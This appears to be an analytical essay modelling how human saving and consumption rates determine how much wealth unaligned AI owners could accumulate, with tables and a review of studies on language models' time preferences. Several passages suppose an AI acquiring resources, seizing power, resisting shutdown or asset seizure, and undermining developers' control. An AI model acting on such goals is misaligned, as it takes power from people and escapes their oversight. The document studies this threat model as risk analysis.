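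When investments are risky, long-run wealth depends on how people invest as well as how much they save. Trammell and Patel point out that among people who save equally, nearly all the wealth eventually goes to those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which means choosing investments to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose that each year an investment either doubles the money staked on it or loses 60% of it, with equal chances. On average it gains 20%. But someone who always stakes everything typically loses about 11% a year, because one good year and one bad year together leave them with 80% of what they had. Someone following the Kelly rule stakes a third of their wealth each year and typically gains about 3% a year. An AI owner that took too much risk could therefore lose ground to humans who consumed quite a lot, even if it consumed nothing itself.

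No family has yet come to own nearly everything, partly because heirs squander fortunes. Patel adds that it was very hard to own a slice of the whole economy before index funds existed. Most of the value created over the past century came from a very small part of the economy that existed at its start, and families who didn't own that part stagnated however little they spent. He worries that owning a slice of everything is getting harder again because more of the gains go to private companies. Trammell expects it to get easier in the long run.

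In the same interview, Imas argued that if people become satiated with capital, returns will fall, so the rich will consume more. Patel replied that returns could hardly be low while the economy was growing explosively. Trammell partly agreed, but said that if each robot can turn into a hundred within a year, the return is enormous measured in robots but may be modest measured in things people want to consume, because robots are also getting cheaper. The estimate requires the return measured in consumption goods, which is one reason to calculate it at 10% as well as at 30%.

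### When a tenth of human wealth is patient

If the holders of a tenth of human wealth consume nothing and everyone else consumes 5% of their wealth a year, then after T years humans retain 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−0.05T) of their potential wealth, whatever the return.

| Years | Wealth retained | Patient owners' part of human wealth | m for humanity | AI share, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
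| 20 | 43% | 23% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 17% | 58% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 11% | 94% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| In the end | 10% | 100% | 0% | 9.2% |

Human wealth never falls below a tenth of what it could have been, and the AI's share never rises above the 9.2% in Christiano's example. If we averaged too early and applied the initial 4.5% rate to all of humanity for a century, we would wrongly conclude that humans retain 1% of what they could have had and the AI owns almost half of everything.

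It is less clear that humanity has kept its share in this case, because a few people own most of what it keeps. Someone outside the patient minority keeps less than 1% of her potential wealth after a century. She may still be getting much richer, but she has almost no say in what happens to the rest of the universe.

A small group of owners might also use humanity's influence very differently from how a majority would, whether for philanthropy or for shrines to themselves. Wealth held by a few people is still safer than wealth held by an unaligned AI if those people care about others at all, or if everyone else can still vote on how to tax them. But it makes sense to report both the fraction that humanity retains and the fraction that a typical person retains, because after a century they differ by a factor of 16.

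### What an AI owner might spend

The comparison so far has assumed that AI owners consume nothing, which is the worst case for humans. The growth of the AI share of wealth depends on the difference between the two consumption rates. If humans consume 5% of their wealth a year and AI owners consume 2%, an AI share of 1% grows to 1.8% after 20 years, compared with 2.7% if AI owners consume nothing. If both consume 5%, the share stays at 1%.

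An AI could have its own reasons to consume. Computing it uses to earn money is a business cost, but computing it uses for something it values in itself is consumption. It might also want to consume sooner because its position is insecure. Suppose it cares only about what it can do while it is running, and it expects a 20% chance each year that someone will shut it down or seize its assets. At γ = 1, this raises its m by 20 percentage points, just as a risk of death does for a person without heirs. An AI whose goals don't depend on its own survival would have less reason to consume soon, because it could leave its wealth to a successor with the same goals.

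Some AI systems may also have wants that take very few resources to satisfy. For example, a system trained with rewards might care mainly about getting a high score on each task. Under a 2026 proposal, developers would find out which such wants an AI has and satisfy them, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The aim is to give the AI less reason to seize power. An AI with only such wants would have little use for a fortune and, like a satiated human, no particular reason to reinvest its surplus.

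However, an AI may have several wants at once. If it cares mostly about its scores and slightly about spreading through the galaxy, then once it has satisfied the first want, it would spend the rest of its wealth on the second. In the same way, the woman in the earlier example spent 99% of her money on a minor cause once she was rich enough.

Patel argues that competition will favour AI systems and AI-run firms that grow, so wants that can absorb any amount of resources should become more common among AI owners over time. The same process favours patient humans. If patient owners hold a tenth of AI-owned wealth and the rest shrinks by 5% a year relative to theirs, AI owners as a group follow the path in the table above, and neither humans nor AI owners gain on the other. AI owners may still be better at keeping to a plan, because, as Trammell and Patel note, committing an AI to a policy may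 be much easier than committing a person.

### How language models choose between sooner and later money

To measure how language models weigh the present against the future, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, with delays from one month to five years. They then calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices, which ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choices were mostly consistent, especially those of newer models, and giving the user a name made almost no difference.

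If we took these rates as ρ and assumed γ is 1, an AI owner would consume between 4% and 11% of its wealth a year, as much as many humans or more. But choices about money are weak evidence about ρ. Anyone who can borrow at 5% should prefer $110 next year to $100 today, however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 now, spend it, and repay the loan next year with money left over. The models may have applied an ordinary interest rate on the user's behalf. When the researchers told 15 of the models which rate the user wanted, each followed it in at least 94% of its choices.

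The answers in another experiment look similar. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models survey questions that people in 53 countries had answered. The typical model's answers equated $100 now with $105 in a year or $259 in ten years, which implies yearly interest of 5% and 10%. Across the models and the 53 countries combined, the typical answers were $200 and $1,000. People demanded far more for waiting, and their implied yearly rate fell as the delay grew, while the models' rate rose.

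Other tests suggest that many models have no stable time preference at all. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. But they also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a deadline of one to five years and offered it either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive after the deadline, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. The most advanced models made this mistake in at most 5% of cases. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between sooner and later payments also didn't fit any consistent pattern of discounting.

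Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, come closer to asking what an AI would choose for itself. They report that the models that reasoned correctly about time were future-oriented when answering as AI decision makers. The same models also chose later payments when prompted to think about the future, so those first answers could reflect how an AI is expected to sound.

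Developers can also change such preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a model's internal activity while it was running, which multiplied the odds that it would favour the long term by about 3.4. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained a model towards a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then matched that attitude closely. They had found all twelve models they tested to be risk averse, whereas Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok found their models mostly risk neutral. An AI owner that was truly risk neutral would stake everything in the earlier example and typically go broke.

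None of these models owned anything or could have enjoyed or lost the money, and most were choosing for someone else. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the patience that a prompt gives an AI negotiator from the patience of the person it represents, and the two can differ completely. An impatient heiress could employ a very patient AI and still consume her fortune. How much an AI that owned capital would consume depends on the goals it got from training and what it could do with its wealth, and imaginary choices about $100 are very weak evidence of either. They give no good reason to assume that AI owners would consume as much as humans, so the estimate should still include the worst case, in which an AI consumes nothing.

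### The full estimate

The estimate assumes that humans start by consuming 5% of their wealth a year, unless they consume a fixed share of a larger income. Rich Norwegians consume about 5%, and the 400 richest Americans at most about 1.7%. Norwegian households as a whole consume roughly 13%, because they own about seven times their yearly income and consume 93% of that income. Wages now pay for much of this consumption, but if people kept consuming as much after wages disappeared, 13% would be a better starting point.

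The first case keeps consumption fixed at 5 units for every 100 units of initial wealth. In the second, consumption grows at half the rate of wealth, as it does under Carroll's square-root rule, so that

retained fraction = (1 − m/r + (m/r) × e^(−rT/2))²,

where m is the rate at the start. In the third case humans always consume half of their income, as rich Norwegians do. The table gives the results after 20 years, assuming that AI owners consume nothing.

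| Human consumption | Return | m at the start | m after 20 years | Wealth retained | AI share, from 1% | AI share, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 57% | 1.7% | 16% |
| Fixed | 30% | 5% | 0.01% | 83% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Grows half as fast as wealth | 10% | 5% | 2.7% | 47% | 2.1% | 19% |
| Grows half as fast as wealth | 30% | 5% | 0.3% | 71% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Half of income | 10% | 5% | 5% | 37% | 2.7% | 23% |
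| Half of income | 30% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 17% | 69% |

A higher return helps humans in the first two cases and hurts them badly in the third. The second case with a 30% return is the most plausible for humanity as a whole, because wants will probably grow more slowly than wealth and the largest owners consume the smallest fraction of their wealth. The next table changes one input of that case at a time.

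| Change to the middle case | Retained after 20 years | Retained when the AI's wealth has grown a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 69% |
| m starts at 2% | 88% | 87% |
| m starts at 15% | 28% | 25% |
| Wants stay fixed | 83% | 83% |
| Wants grow as fast as wealth | 37% | 10% |
| Return of 10% | 47% | 25% |

The starting rate affects the result most over 20 years, but over longer periods it matters more whether wants keep pace with wealth. When the starting rate is high and wants keep pace, humans lose nearly everything, as in the last row of the previous table.

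AI advisers could affect both inputs. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares a language model's advice with a standard theory of how people should spread their consumption over a lifetime. The language model advises people to draw down their wealth more slowly than the theory does, sometimes by less than 4% a year, a rate the theory hardly ever recommends. If everyone consumed exactly 4% a year, humans would retain 45% after 20 years. But the language model's recommended consumption also closely follows income, which would be costly if returns rose sixfold.

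Patient people limit the AI's share of wealth even in the worst case. If everyone consumes half of their income at a return of 30%, an AI that starts with 1% of all wealth owns 91% by the time its own wealth has grown a millionfold. If people who consume nothing own 1% of human wealth at the start, the AI ends with 48%, and if they own 10%, it ends with 9%. In this case, no other input on the human side affects the long-run result as much as the share of wealth these people start with.

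A majority could also change the result by taxing savers or requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth. Trammell and Patel discuss both as ways to limit inequality. If these rules applied only to humans and not to AI owners, they would shrink the human fortunes that were keeping up with a patient AI's wealth, without slowing the growth of that wealth.
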